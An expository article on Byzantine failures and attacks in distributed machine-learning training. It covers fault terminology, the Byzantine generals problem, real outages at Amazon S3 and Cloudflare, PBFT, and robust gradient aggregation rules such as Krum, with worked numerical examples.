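# Byzantine Failures and Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Learning

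## Distributed training, faults, failures and attacks

Distributed learning trains one machine-learning model on many computers, called workers, at once. Each worker processes a share of the training data and contributes its results to the model. Some workers may send wrong results because a chip multiplies incorrectly, a program has a bug, or somebody has taken over the machine to ruin the model. Computer scientists call a worker Byzantine if it may do anything at all. The name comes from a 1982 paper about the generals of a Byzantine army, some of whom are traitors. Researchers sometimes use "Byzantine failures" and "Byzantine attacks" interchangeably, and sometimes use the first for accidents and the second for sabotage. Sorting out these terms requires knowing what a worker does during training and how engineers who study broken computers separate a cause from its effects.

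### One round of training

A model can be treated as a long list of numbers, called its parameters. A cost function measures how badly the model does on the training data, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce the cost. The gradient of the cost is a list with one entry per parameter, giving how steeply the cost rises when that parameter increases slightly. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters therefore lowers the cost. Computing the exact gradient requires all the training data, so in practice a machine estimates it from a random sample. Training with these estimates is called stochastic gradient descent.

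Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe the distributed version as a series of rounds with one server and n workers. At the start of round t the server sends the current parameters, x(t), to every worker. Each worker draws a sample from its data, computes an estimate V of the gradient and sends it back. The server then combines the n estimates with some function F, the aggregation rule, and updates the model:

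x(t+1) = x(t) − γ(t) · F(V₁, …, Vₙ)

Here γ(t) is the step size, a small positive number. In ordinary training F is the average, (V₁ + … + Vₙ)/n. For example, if a model has a single parameter, currently 1, and four workers send 2, 3, 2 and 3, the average is 2.5. With a step size of 0.1, the new parameter is 1 − 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.75, and the next round starts from that value.

The largest training clusters can run without the server. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta in which each group of several thousand GPUs (the processors that do most of the arithmetic) trains on its own part of the data. The groups exchange gradients directly, and every group applies the same sum. The update formula stays the same, but many machines evaluate F instead of the server.

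Federated learning uses the same kind of round, but the machines have different owners. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a setting in which several parties, called clients, work on one learning problem under the coordination of a central server. Each client keeps its raw data and sends only updates. The clients may be a few hospitals or a vast number of phones; Google trains parts of its phone keyboard this way. With phones, the server typically picks between 50 and 5,000 devices for a round and sends them the parameters and a training program. Each device may take many gradient steps on its own data before it replies. Avent and colleagues expect 5% or more of the phones to drop out of any round, because a battery runs low or a user picks the phone up.

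A datacentre operator can inspect a suspicious machine, rerun its computation or remove it. In federated learning on phones, the operator receives updates from devices that other people own, computed on data the operator never sees, and each device will likely take part only once in the whole task. A strange update may come from an honest user with unusual data, a broken phone, or someone who rewrote the training program, and the operator often can't tell which from the update alone.

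### Fault, error, failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard vocabulary for faults and failures, intended for people who work on breakdowns as well as those who work on intrusions. A failure, which is what a user notices, is the event in which the service that a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or presumed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years without causing an error, and many errors never lead to a failure, for instance because a program overwrites the bad value before anything reads it.

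Silent data corruption on Meta's cluster shows the chain from fault to error to failure. In this kind of corruption, hardware returns a wrong result without raising an error signal, and the engineers noticed it only through evaluations of the model. In one instance, Salpekar and colleagues traced the problem to 32 neighbouring parameters, out of two trillion, that had abruptly jumped by more than ten million. They looked up which server those parameters belonged to and found the faulty host with diagnostic tools. The defect in the host is the fault, the 32 wrong numbers are the error, and the model's bad behaviour in evaluation is the failure.

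The chain from fault to error to failure also repeats at every level of a system. A component fails when it delivers a wrong result, and that failure is a fault in the larger system. A worker that sends a wrong gradient has failed, but for the training run the same event is a fault, which becomes an error once the server averages the gradient into the parameters. This probably explains some of the loose use of "Byzantine fault" and "Byzantine failure" as synonyms, since the right term depends on where one draws the system's boundary.

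### Causes on one side, behaviour on the other

Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, two of which, objective and intent, bear on attacks. By objective, a fault is malicious if a person introduced it to harm the system, and nonmalicious otherwise. By intent, nonmalicious human faults are either nondeliberate mistakes, such as a typing error in a configuration file, or deliberate bad decisions, such as skipping a procedure to save time without realising what damage may follow. Malicious faults are not divided by intent because they are all deliberate. A participant who invents gradients to collect a payment fits this scheme badly, because he knows that his work is worthless but does not aim to harm the model.

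The definition "a malicious external fault is an attack" makes an attack a kind of fault, which puts it at the start of the chain that leads to failure. An external fault can only do damage where the system already has a vulnerability, an internal weakness that lets the fault in. A server that averages whatever it receives has such a weakness. Read strictly, the definition excludes a logic bomb that a developer hides in the software beforehand, because it is malicious but internal, although in everyday usage that is also an attack.

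Byzantine behaviour appears in the classification of failures, which considers whether the content or timing of a system's output is wrong, whether an alarm is raised, how serious the consequences are, and whether all users perceive the same thing. If different users perceive different things, the failure is inconsistent. Inconsistent failures are usually called Byzantine, a definition that does not specify a cause.

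So "attack" names a cause and "Byzantine failure" names behaviour that others observe. Asking whether an incident was a Byzantine failure or an attack is a bit like asking whether a fire was large or deliberate. It can be both, or neither, and all the combinations occur:

| What the server observes | By accident | By an adversary's choice |
|---|---|---|
| The worker goes silent for good | GPU memory breaks | An intruder shuts the machine down |
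| Some replies are late or missing | A phone loses its connection | An intruder holds replies back to stall the round |
| The worker sends a wrong gradient | A chip miscalculates | An intruder sends a gradient that spoils the model |

The top right cell is an attack in which the worker only crashes. The bottom left cell is a Byzantine failure, in the usual machine learning sense, with no attacker.

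That usual sense is wider than the one in the 2004 taxonomy. The taxonomy's definition requires inconsistency between at least two receivers, so a worker that reports to a single server could never fail in a Byzantine way, whatever it sent. Sending different messages to receivers that should get the same one is called equivocation, and it becomes possible once machines exchange gradients directly, as they do at Meta. Work on machine learning follows the broader tradition of Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990), which defines a Byzantine failure as one where the component "can exhibit arbitrary and malicious behavior", perhaps in collusion with other faulty components.

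The word "malicious" in a definition of Byzantine behaviour makes better sense as a description of the worst case than of the cause, since a worn-out chip has no malice. A proof that training survives arbitrary behaviour has to cover the most damaging behaviour possible, which is easiest to picture as chosen by an opponent. Blanchard and colleagues give their Byzantine workers full knowledge of the system and let them collaborate, although the practical causes they name are stalled processes and skewed samples of data. The abstract of *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) describes systems "prone to adversarial attacks" and then refers to the same machines as ones that "suffer Byzantine faults". *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) counts software bugs, hardware defects, lost messages and hacked machines all as Byzantine.

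Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019) write in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* that the threat model of Byzantine attacks "subsumes" malfunctioning machines. A threat model is a statement of what misbehaving workers can do, what they know, whether they coordinate, and how many of them there are. The claim is right about guarantees, because a defence that holds against every possible message also holds against accidental ones. It would be wrong to read it as a claim about causes, since a malfunction is not an attack.

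### From crash to arbitrary behaviour

Behaviour comes in degrees, and researchers have long arranged the degrees in an order. Cristian, Aghili and colleagues (1995), in *Atomic broadcast*, derived a family of communication protocols for "increasingly general failure classes", and *Failure modes in distributed systems* (2013) writes out a longer version of the sequence:

- Fail-stop: the machine stops, and the other machines can detect that it has.
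- Crash: the machine stops and sends nothing more, but the others may be unable to tell a dead machine from a slow one.
- Omission: some messages never arrive, while others do.
- Timing, or performance: the content is right but comes at the wrong time, usually too late.
- Authentication-detectable Byzantine: the machine may misbehave freely, except that receivers can recognise a forged or altered message.
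- Byzantine: anything.

Each class contains the ones before it. A crash is an omission of every message after a certain moment, an omission is a delay that never ends, and arbitrary behaviour includes every possible fault. The second-to-last class is of limited help in training, because a digital signature proves which worker sent a gradient but not whether the worker computed it correctly.

In a training round, silence is almost literally a special case of sending a wrong value. If a worker's gradient fails to arrive in time, the server in the model of Blanchard and colleagues treats it as zero. Meta's engineers do this deliberately by having a group of GPUs that is still recovering from a breakdown contribute a gradient of zero while the others continue training. In the toy example, if the fourth worker falls silent, the average drops from 2.5 to 1.75 and the parameter moves to 0.825 instead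 of 0.75, a shorter step in the right direction. If the fourth worker sends −1,007 instead, the average becomes −250 and the parameter moves to 26. Robust aggregation rules limit the influence of any minority of workers to try to prevent the unlimited damage a wrong value can do.

Protection against wider classes of failure requires more resources. Schneider considers a service that runs as identical copies that process the same requests in the same order. To survive t fail-stop failures, it needs t + 1 copies, since any copy that still answers is right. To survive t Byzantine failures, it needs 2t + 1, so that correct answers stay in the majority. Surviving ten failures therefore takes 21 copies instead of 11 if the failures are Byzantine. He thought this extra protection prudent for life-critical systems, and fail-stop assumptions good enough for most other applications. Avižienis and colleagues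 warn that the extra machinery can itself fail, so a system built for Byzantine faults may end up less dependable overall.

The order ranks failure classes by generality, not by how often they occur or how much they disrupt training. Most large training runs are synchronous, so every machine waits for the slowest. *Mycroft* (2025) describes jobs that hang without any obvious alert because one exchange of data between GPUs got stuck, and jobs that run slowly because of a few slow machines. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) separates explicit failures, which leave an error message or an exit code, from implicit ones such as hangs and odd training curves, whose causes are harder to find. At scale, even plain breakdowns can take up more than half of the running time. With 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues estimate a failure every 18 minutes and a restart of up to 10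 minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for training. Letting the healthy groups of GPUs continue training raised this to 80%.

In an earlier job on about 32,000 GPUs, numerical problems and silent data corruption accounted for only 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total. They came from just seven hosts, but finding the root causes took from several hours to several days. This share probably understates how often wrong values occur, because the table lists only interruptions, and a corrupted gradient can go unnoticed without causing one.

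Even the Byzantine model limits the number of misbehaving workers. Blanchard and colleagues allow at most f of the n workers to be Byzantine, and Schneider caps failures at t, assuming that machines fail independently. Accidents can break that assumption as easily as attackers can. If every worker runs the same buggy software, one fault makes all n of them wrong at once and in the same way, leaving no correct majority to outvote the faulty workers. Avižienis and colleagues call this a common-mode failure.

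## The 1982 generals' problem and machines that fail without an enemy

*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) described the problem two years before it was named. In the paper, n processors exchange messages only in pairs, and each holds a private value, such as its clock reading. At most m of the processors are faulty, and nobody knows which ones. The processors must agree on one value. If all of them work, they can do this by exchanging readings and taking the average.

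One faulty processor can prevent the working ones from agreeing. Suppose two working clocks read 10 and 12, and a broken third processor sends 2 to the first and 26 to the second. The first computes an average of 8 and the second an average of 16, although both followed the procedure. Taking medians doesn't help, since they also differ, at 10 and 12. The broken processor is equivocating, meaning that it sends different values to different processors. Some teachers still treat equivocation as the definition of Byzantine failure, as Blanton (2026) does in the university lecture *Byzantine Agreement*.

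In his later notes on the 1980 paper, Lamport credits the formulation of the problem to people who were already working on SIFT, a fault-tolerant computer, before he joined them. He added the generals later to publicize the problem. In his notes on the 1982 paper, he recalls thinking that Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem drew more attention than it deserved because it was told as a story, so he wrote a story too. The generals were Albanian until a colleague pointed out that Albanians might read it. He says he wrote the second paper mainly to give the problem its new name.

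*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) uses the language of traitors almost throughout, but its first sentence is about "malfunctioning components that give conflicting information to different parts of the system". Near the end, the paper translates the story back into hardware. The commander is the unit that produces an input, the lieutenants are the processors that use it, and "loyal" means nonfaulty. A traitor is therefore any faulty component, whether or not anyone wants it to fail.

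### Why three generals cannot cope with one traitor

In the story, a commanding general sends an order to his n − 1 lieutenants, who can also talk to one another. A solution has to meet two interactive consistency conditions:

- IC1: All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- IC2: If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends.

If the commander is a traitor, IC2 does not apply, and IC1 requires only that the loyal lieutenants all follow the same order, whatever it is. Similarly, if a sensor is broken, the protocol ensures only that the processors all use the same value from it, even if that value is wrong. Lamport and colleagues therefore recommend several sensors as well as several processors for important inputs.

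Now take one commander and two lieutenants, one traitor among the three, and two possible orders, "attack" and "retreat". The generals send what the paper calls oral messages, which means that the sender controls the content completely and can claim to have heard anything. Three situations matter:

| Traitor | What Lieutenant 1 hears | What Lieutenant 2 hears |
|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 2 | Commander: "attack". Lieutenant 2: "he said retreat" | (traitor) |
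| Lieutenant 1 | (traitor) | Commander: "retreat". Lieutenant 1: "he said attack" |
| Commander | Commander: "attack". Lieutenant 2: "he said retreat" | Commander: "retreat". Lieutenant 1: "he said attack" |

When Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, the loyal commander has ordered an attack, so IC2 requires Lieutenant 1 to attack. When the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 1 hears the same messages. He can't tell the two cases apart, so he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander orders him to, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat, which violates IC1.

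Pease and colleagues proved in 1980 that no procedure works, even if the lieutenants can exchange messages for an unlimited number of rounds. The 1982 paper gives the short argument above but warns readers to distrust it, because equally plausible "proofs" in this area had supported false results. It refers them to the 1980 paper for a rigorous proof.

The general bound follows from the case of three generals and one traitor, which has no solution. If a method let 3m generals cope with m traitors, three generals could use it by each simulating m of them. A single traitor among the three would then control at most m simulated generals, which the method can handle by assumption. The three generals would have solved the unsolvable case, so no such method can exist. With oral messages, coping with m traitors therefore requires at least 3m + 1 generals.

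Four generals can reach agreement even if one is a traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each takes the majority of the three values he holds. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant holds the true order twice and a false one once. If the commander is the traitor and sends three different values, all three lieutenants hold the same three values, find no majority, and default to retreat. Tolerating m traitors takes m + 1 rounds of messages, and the number of messages grows quickly. With seven generals and two traitors, the last round alone takes 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 messages.

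Schneider's replicated service needed only 21 copies to survive ten Byzantine failures, whereas the generals' bound gives 31. The numbers differ because the service takes a majority vote on outputs, which works only if all the good copies started from the same input, while the generals' problem is how to agree on that input. If a single training server receives every gradient, no other receiver can hold a different set, so the generals' bound doesn't directly apply.

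Approximate agreement is no easier than exact agreement, even though clocks and gradients are numbers and small differences do little harm. Lamport and colleagues let the commander name a time of attack and ask only that loyal lieutenants attack within ten minutes of one another, and of the commander's time if he is loyal. If three generals, one of them a traitor, could do this, they could use one o'clock to mean "attack" and two o'clock to mean "retreat". A lieutenant whose time was 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one whose time was 1:50 or later would retreat. A lieutenant with a time in between would copy the other's decision, or retreat if the other was also undecided. The generals would then have reached exact agreement, which is impossible for three generals when one is a traitor.

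### What signatures change

A traitor gains his advantage by misreporting what others said. Suppose each general signs his orders, nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed order undetected, and anyone can check a signature. A treacherous lieutenant can then no longer invent a "retreat" order from a loyal commander. A treacherous commander can still send "attack" to one lieutenant and "retreat" to the other, but when the lieutenants show each other their orders, both see that he signed contradictory ones. They then know he is the traitor, and both apply the same fixed rule for such cases.

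With signed messages, three generals can cope with one traitor. Signatures make the problem solvable for any number of traitors, m, though with fewer than m + 2 generals it is trivial because at most one general is loyal. In his notes on the 1980 paper, Lamport gives a different figure, 2m + 1 processors with signatures, and doesn't explain the discrepancy. He probably had in mind a whole working system, in which the good processors must also outvote the bad ones after agreeing on an input.

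How hard a signature must be to forge depends on what is producing the false messages, and here the cause of the failure enters the theory. In section 6 of the 1982 paper, Lamport and colleagues distinguish two cases, "random malfunction" and "malicious intelligence". For random malfunction they offer a signature that takes one multiplication. A message M is a positive number below P, where P is a power of two. Each processor has a secret odd number K below P and signs with

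S(M) = M · K mod P,

the remainder when P divides M · K. The receiver has the inverse of K, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by K modulo P, and checks that multiplying the signature by it returns M.

With P = 16 and K = 5, the inverse is 13, because 5 × 13 = 65 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 16. The signature of the message 3 is 5 × 3 = 15. To check it, the receiver multiplies 15 by 13 to get 195, which leaves a remainder of 3, the original message. A broken processor that emits random numbers produces the right signature with probability 1 in 16. With 32-bit numbers, the chance is about 1 in 4.3 billion.

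The scheme does not stop a person from forging signatures. Someone who sees the message 3 with its signature 15 can multiply 15 by 11, the inverse of 3, and get 165, which leaves a remainder of 5, the secret key. Every receiver can also work out the key from the inverse it needs for checking. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* treats making signatures as a cryptography problem when the processor is sound but "operated by a human who is trying to disrupt the system", and refers to the founding papers of public-key cryptography for solutions.

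The 1980 paper distinguished random faults from malicious ones before anyone called either Byzantine. It noted that where faults are due to "random errors rather than to malicious intelligence", any function that suitably scrambles the data can serve as a signature. The agreement algorithm and its proof are the same for both causes. Only the assumption that nobody can forge a signature has to be justified differently.

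Lamport later complained that most people missed this. They assumed that a signature had to withstand an intelligent opponent, thought such signatures took too much computation, and used 3m + 1 processors where 2m + 1 would have been enough. Treating every fault as an attack is safe, but for m = 1 it means using four processors when three may be enough for a machine that no one is attacking.

Engineers who work closer to the circuits are less keen on signatures of any kind. *The real Byzantine Generals* (2004), by Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, calls cryptography "not a useful solution to the problem in actual systems". Lamport and colleagues had already described the underlying difficulty, which is that a faulty unit can put a marginal signal on a wire that some processors read as 0 and others as 1. If the bits of the signature are also marginal, some receivers may accept it while others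 reject it. The 2004 paper holds that most solutions must include a circuit that turns a marginal signal into a definite 0 or 1.

The paper also aims to dispel a common belief that the whole problem is a myth, which it suggests may come from the human characters in the earlier literature. The story about traitors attracted attention, but it seems to have misled some of the people who most needed to understand the problem. In 1997, a former Boeing engineer told Lamport that the company's passenger-plane designers had known of the problem since 1986, but that those working on its military aircraft and on the space station did not understand it in the late 1980s and early 1990s. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, 2003) recounts incidents in the digital controls of a major commercial aircraft type that, according to RVS's summary, almost led to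 the grounding of the type.

### One wrong bit at Amazon

The outage of Amazon's storage service S3 on 20 July 2008 shows how such a failure can happen without an attacker. S3 stores files for other companies on a large number of servers, which use a gossip protocol to track which of the others are working. Whenever one server contacts another, the two exchange information about the state of the system before processing the customer's request. This spreads information about a failed server quickly without a central machine.

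Amazon Web Services' *Amazon S3 Availability Event* (2008) reports that at 8:40 a.m. Pacific time errors began to climb in all S3 datacentres at once, and that ten minutes later very few requests were succeeding. The engineers reduced the load on the system in several stages, but this did not help. At 9:41 they found that many servers were spending almost all their time gossiping and that a disproportionate number had failed while doing so. At 10:32 they decided to stop all communication between the servers, erase the shared state and start again. The European site was back to normal at 3:10 p.m. and the American one at 4:58 p.m.

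The cause was a handful of messages that each had one flipped bit. Amazon wrote, in an explanation reprinted by Data Center Knowledge, that each message was "still intelligible, but the system state information was incorrect". For example, flipping the first bit of the binary number 0010, which is 2, gives 1010, which is 10. Because 10 is also a valid number, the receiver has no reason to reject it. *Root Cause* (2008), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, confirms the diagnosis in one sentence. Amazon named no physical cause for the flipped bits and mentioned no intruder.

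If the affected servers had crashed, the others would have used the gossip to route around them. Instead, healthy servers accepted false information and passed it on. By the broad definition used in machine learning, this was a Byzantine failure, because some messages looked right but had wrong content. It may not meet the narrower definition, equivocation, because Amazon didn't report whether any one server sent conflicting states to different peers. The case also shows why it can be hard to count misbehaving machines, since a server that accurately repeats a false message has no defect of its own but looks faulty to its neighbours.

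Amazon already protected customers' files with checksums, short numbers computed from the data that the receiver computes again and compares, but it had not protected the gossip messages between servers. After the outage, its engineers added checksums to those messages so that servers could log and reject corrupted ones. They also changed the gossip about failed servers to reduce its volume. A plain checksum protects against random malfunction in the sense of the 1982 paper. A stray bit flip will almost always make the message and checksum disagree, but an intruder who rewrites the message can compute a new checksum to match.

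Not every incident called a Byzantine failure is one. *A Byzantine failure in the real world*, by Lianza and Snook, describes an outage at the internet company Cloudflare on 2 November 2020 that impaired its control panel and programming interface for six hours and 33 minutes. A network switch partially failed for six minutes and dropped some of its traffic. Three machines kept a shared record of the system's configuration, using a protocol that assumes each machine either gives correct information or gives none. Node 1 lost contact with the leader, node 3, while node 2 could still reach both. Node 1 kept calling elections and voting for itself, node 2 kept voting for node 3, and the ties blocked all changes to the record. Two database systems that depended on the record then switched to new primary copies, and a defect in the management software forced a rebuild of the spare copies. That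 slow rebuild accounts for most of the outage's length.

The original account called this failure Byzantine because the machines had conflicting views of reality. Its postscript accepts other specialists' objection that this was an omission fault, since messages went missing but no machine sent a false one. Both kinds of fault can produce conflicting views, but an omission fault takes far fewer resources to tolerate.

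### An adversary with limits, and failures that must be independent

By the late 1990s, attacks had become a leading reason to tolerate Byzantine failures. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) justifies its algorithm by the growth of "malicious attacks and software errors", both of which can make a machine behave arbitrarily. The journal version, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, adds operators' mistakes. The algorithm runs a service on n = 3f + 1 copies, called replicas, and tolerates up to f that misbehave. It works over networks like the internet, where nobody can tell a dead machine from a slow one.

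That uncertainty gives a second way to derive the same bound. Up to f replicas may never answer, so the system must be able to proceed after hearing from n − f. But the replicas that haven't answered may be honest and slow, in which case f of those that did answer may be faulty. The n − 2f honest answers must outnumber the f faulty ones, so n must exceed 3f. With four replicas, one of them faulty, the system proceeds on three answers, at least two of them honest.

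The algorithm blocks equivocation by requiring agreement from overlapping sets of replicas. One replica, the primary, gives each request a number that fixes its place in the order. A corrupt primary might give the same number to two different requests and send one to each half of the group. Before a replica treats a numbering as settled within the group, it needs matching messages from 2f + 1 replicas, including the primary. Any two sets of that size, out of 3f + 1, share at least f + 1 members, so two conflicting numberings could both be settled only if at least one honest replica backed both, which honest replicas don't do. Further exchanges preserve the order if the group replaces its primary. The client accepts a result once f + 1 replicas have returned it.

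Castro and Liskov assume an adversary that can coordinate the faulty machines, delay messages and slow down honest machines in whatever way does the most damage. It can't delay honest machines forever, and its computing power is limited, so with very high probability it can't forge an honest machine's signature or find two messages with the same digest (a short fingerprint that stands in for the whole message). This adversary acts deliberately, and the multiplication signature from 1982 would fail against it at once.

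The ability to delay replicas matters because earlier systems, Rampart and SecureRing, removed replicas that seemed to have failed. An attacker could take over one replica, keep it behaving correctly, and slow the honest ones until the group expelled enough of them. No replica has to send a wrong value until the attacker controls a third of the remaining group, when these systems stop guaranteeing correct results. Accidental delays could affect the same machines, but they would be unlikely to occur in the right order and then be followed by wrong values that take advantage of the smaller group.

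In practice, the paper's most vulnerable assumption is "We assume independent node failures." Schneider's bound depends on the same assumption, which a common-mode failure violates. Suppose each of four replicas has a 1% chance of misbehaving in a given month. If the failures are independent, the probability that two or more misbehave together is about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700. If all four instead run the same program, and the 1% is the chance that a bug in it strikes, the whole group fails with a probability of 1 in 100, no better than a single machine.

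Replication even helps trigger such a bug in every replica. The algorithm requires deterministic replicas, which produce the same result from the same state and request, and it delivers every request to all of them in the same order. A request that triggers a deterministic bug in one replica will therefore trigger it in all the others, and the client, which needs f + 1 matching replies, will accept any wrong answer that results. Castro and Liskov concede that the algorithm cannot mask an error that occurs at all replicas. It can mask errors that occur at one replica at a time, such as bugs that depend on chance timing, and their test system kept running after it encountered one.

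Corruption can also spread from one copy to another. Microsoft's *Confidence in the Cloud*, which discusses the S3 outage, describes a main process that regularly sends its state to a backup. When corrupted data crashes the main process, the backup takes over with the same corrupted data and soon crashes too.

An attacker can deliberately cause failures that are not independent. If he finds a hole in one replica and the others are identical, he can break into all of them the same way with almost no extra effort. He can also keep the machines he controls behaving correctly until he has more than f of them. One can at least try to estimate f for accidents from failure records, but for attacks the number depends on how much separate work the intruder must do to break into each additional machine.

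Castro and Liskov's remedy is that each replica should run different service code on a different operating system, with its own root password and administrator. Different code helps against both software bugs and intruders, while separate passwords do nothing against bugs. Their performance tests ran on four identical workstations with the same version of the same operating system, and measured speed with no failure of the primary. The resulting file service was only 3% slower than the standard one, but that figure doesn't account for the work of building and maintaining four different versions.

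That cost is considerable, and separately written programs may still not fail independently. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, a blog review of the 1999 paper, muratbuffalo (2020) objects that having separate teams write the same program is difficult and doesn't always work, because developers tend to make similar mistakes in the same tricky places.

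## Krum, 2017: the Byzantine model enters machine learning

Castro and Liskov's replicas all process the same requests, so a client can accept an answer that enough of them give. Training workers each compute on different data, so two honest workers almost never send the same gradient, and a server can't find the right one by counting identical answers. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proposed an aggregation rule for this situation, called Krum after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire.

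The Krum paper's title refers to adversaries, but its abstract lists software bugs, network asynchrony, biases in local datasets and attackers as causes of one kind of failure. A short conference version, *Brief Announcement* by Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, mentions only "malicious adversaries" in its abstract and only accidental causes in its introduction. The papers can be this loose about causes because their mathematics does not depend on them.

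### Why one worker can control an average

Blanchard and colleagues assume that the gradient estimates of correct workers are independent, follow the same probability distribution, and equal the true gradient g on average. A Byzantine worker may send any vector, including one that depends on what the others send. The server knows that at most f of the n workers are Byzantine, but not which ones.

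A worker with flawless hardware and software but skewed data doesn't count as correct, because its estimates are biased. The model therefore treats it as Byzantine, which is why the list of causes includes biased data as well as attackers.

Ordinary averaging fails in this model, and so does any weighted average. Suppose the server computes

F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ

where none of the weights λ is zero, and suppose worker n wants the result to be some vector U. It sends

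Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

Substituting this into the formula for F cancels every other worker's contribution and leaves F = U. For example, if six honest workers send gradients that add up to 6, the seventh can make the average −5 by sending 7 × (−5) − 6 = −41. If the seventh worker has a smaller weight, it just has to send a larger number. A weight of zero would stop it, but the server would have to identify which worker to ignore.

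To make the average exactly equal a chosen U, a worker must know the other gradients, and a broken chip doesn't. The chip can still push the average arbitrarily far in some direction, which is enough to ruin training. Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker would probably avoid this method because such large gradients are easy to notice. An attack is harder to stop when its updates are crafted to look ordinary.

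### Seven workers, two of them broken

In a small example, seven workers train a model with one parameter, and the server assumes that at most two of them misbehave. Five honest workers send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.05 and 1.35, which average 1.0. The other two share a defect and both send −100. The average of all seven is about −27.9, so the model moves in the wrong direction, almost 28 times as far as the honest average would have moved it.

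The median, the middle value of the seven, is 0.9. If n is greater than 2f, the median equals an honest value or lies between two honest values, whatever the misbehaving workers send. A trimmed mean drops the f highest and f lowest values and averages the rest, here 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which gives 0.87. For a model with many parameters, the server takes the median or trimmed mean of each parameter's entries separately.

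Krum compares whole vectors instead. For each worker i, the server finds the n − f − 2 other vectors closest to Vᵢ and adds up the squared distances to them:

s(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖², summed over those n − f − 2 neighbours.

It then uses the vector with the lowest score as the gradient for the round. With n = 7 and f = 2, each vector has three neighbours:

| Vector sent | Its three nearest neighbours | Score |
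|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.05 | 0.2525 |
| 0.9 | 1.0, 1.05, 0.7 | 0.0725 |
| 1.0 | 1.05, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.1025 |
| 1.05 | 1.0, 0.9, 1.35 | 0.1150 |
| 1.35 | 1.05, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.4150 |
| −100 (both) | −100, 0.7, 0.9 | 20,321.30 |

Krum selects 0.9. The two broken workers send identical vectors, but each vector is scored on its distance to its three nearest neighbours, and two of those are honest vectors about 100 away.

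A simpler rule would pick the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. It copes with the two broken workers, picking 0.7, but fails if two workers cooperate. Suppose one sends −100 and the other sends −15.83, which is the resulting average of all seven values. The average minimises the sum of squared distances, so the server picks −15.83. Two broken chips would hardly produce this pair of numbers by chance, so the cause of the misbehaviour affects which rule is good enough. Krum ignores distant vectors when it scores a candidate, gives −15.83 a score of about 837, and again selects 0.9.

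The server could also examine every group of n − f vectors and use the most tightly clustered one. Blanchard and colleagues rejected this because it required too much computation. With 100 workers and f = 20, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ such groups, while Krum needs only the distances between 4,950 pairs of vectors.

### What the condition n > 2f + 2 guarantees

Krum can select a Byzantine vector, but the proof shows that a selected vector can't be far from the honest ones. Of the n − f − 2 neighbours of any vector, at most f are Byzantine, so at least n − 2f − 2 are honest. If n is greater than 2f + 2, at least one neighbour is honest, so a vector far from all the honest ones gets a high score. With five workers and f = 2, each vector would have only one neighbour. Two broken workers that both send −100 would then each have a score of zero, and Krum would select one of their vectors.

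Blanchard and colleagues left open whether the condition could be weaker. Newer versions of the rule work whenever n is greater than 2f. One of them counts one more neighbour, which would be enough to keep it from choosing −100 when two of five workers send that value.

The formal guarantee is about direction. Blanchard and colleagues call a rule (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, for an angle α below 90 degrees, if its expected output E[F] satisfies

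⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0,

where the left-hand side is the scalar product with the true gradient. When this is positive, a sufficiently small step lowers the cost on average. A further condition keeps rare, very large outputs under control. For Krum,

sin α = η · √d · σ / ‖g‖,

where d is the number of parameters, √d · σ is the typical distance between an honest estimate and the true gradient, and η is a factor that depends on n and f. The guarantee holds only if the right-hand side is below 1.

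For seven workers and f = 2, η is about 7.3, so the noise in the honest workers' gradients has to be less than roughly a seventh of the true gradient's size. The five honest values above scatter by about 0.21 around 1.0, which is too much, so the theorem doesn't cover the example even though Krum does well in it. Workers could reduce the noise enough by computing each gradient on about two and a half times as much data. But the gradient shrinks toward zero near a minimum, so no fixed sample size is enough there. The theorem therefore guarantees only that training reaches a region where the gradient is small compared with the noise.

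Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, object that real training often violates such noise assumptions. In their scheme each honest worker sends a running average of its gradients, called momentum:

m(t) = β · m(t−1) + (1 − β) · gradient(t), with β between 0 and 1.

The momentums of honest workers move closer together as training proceeds, which makes misbehaving workers' messages easier to distinguish from ordinary noise. With momentum, several aggregation rules, including a variant of Krum, provably converge under standard assumptions whenever fewer than half of the workers misbehave (f < n/2).

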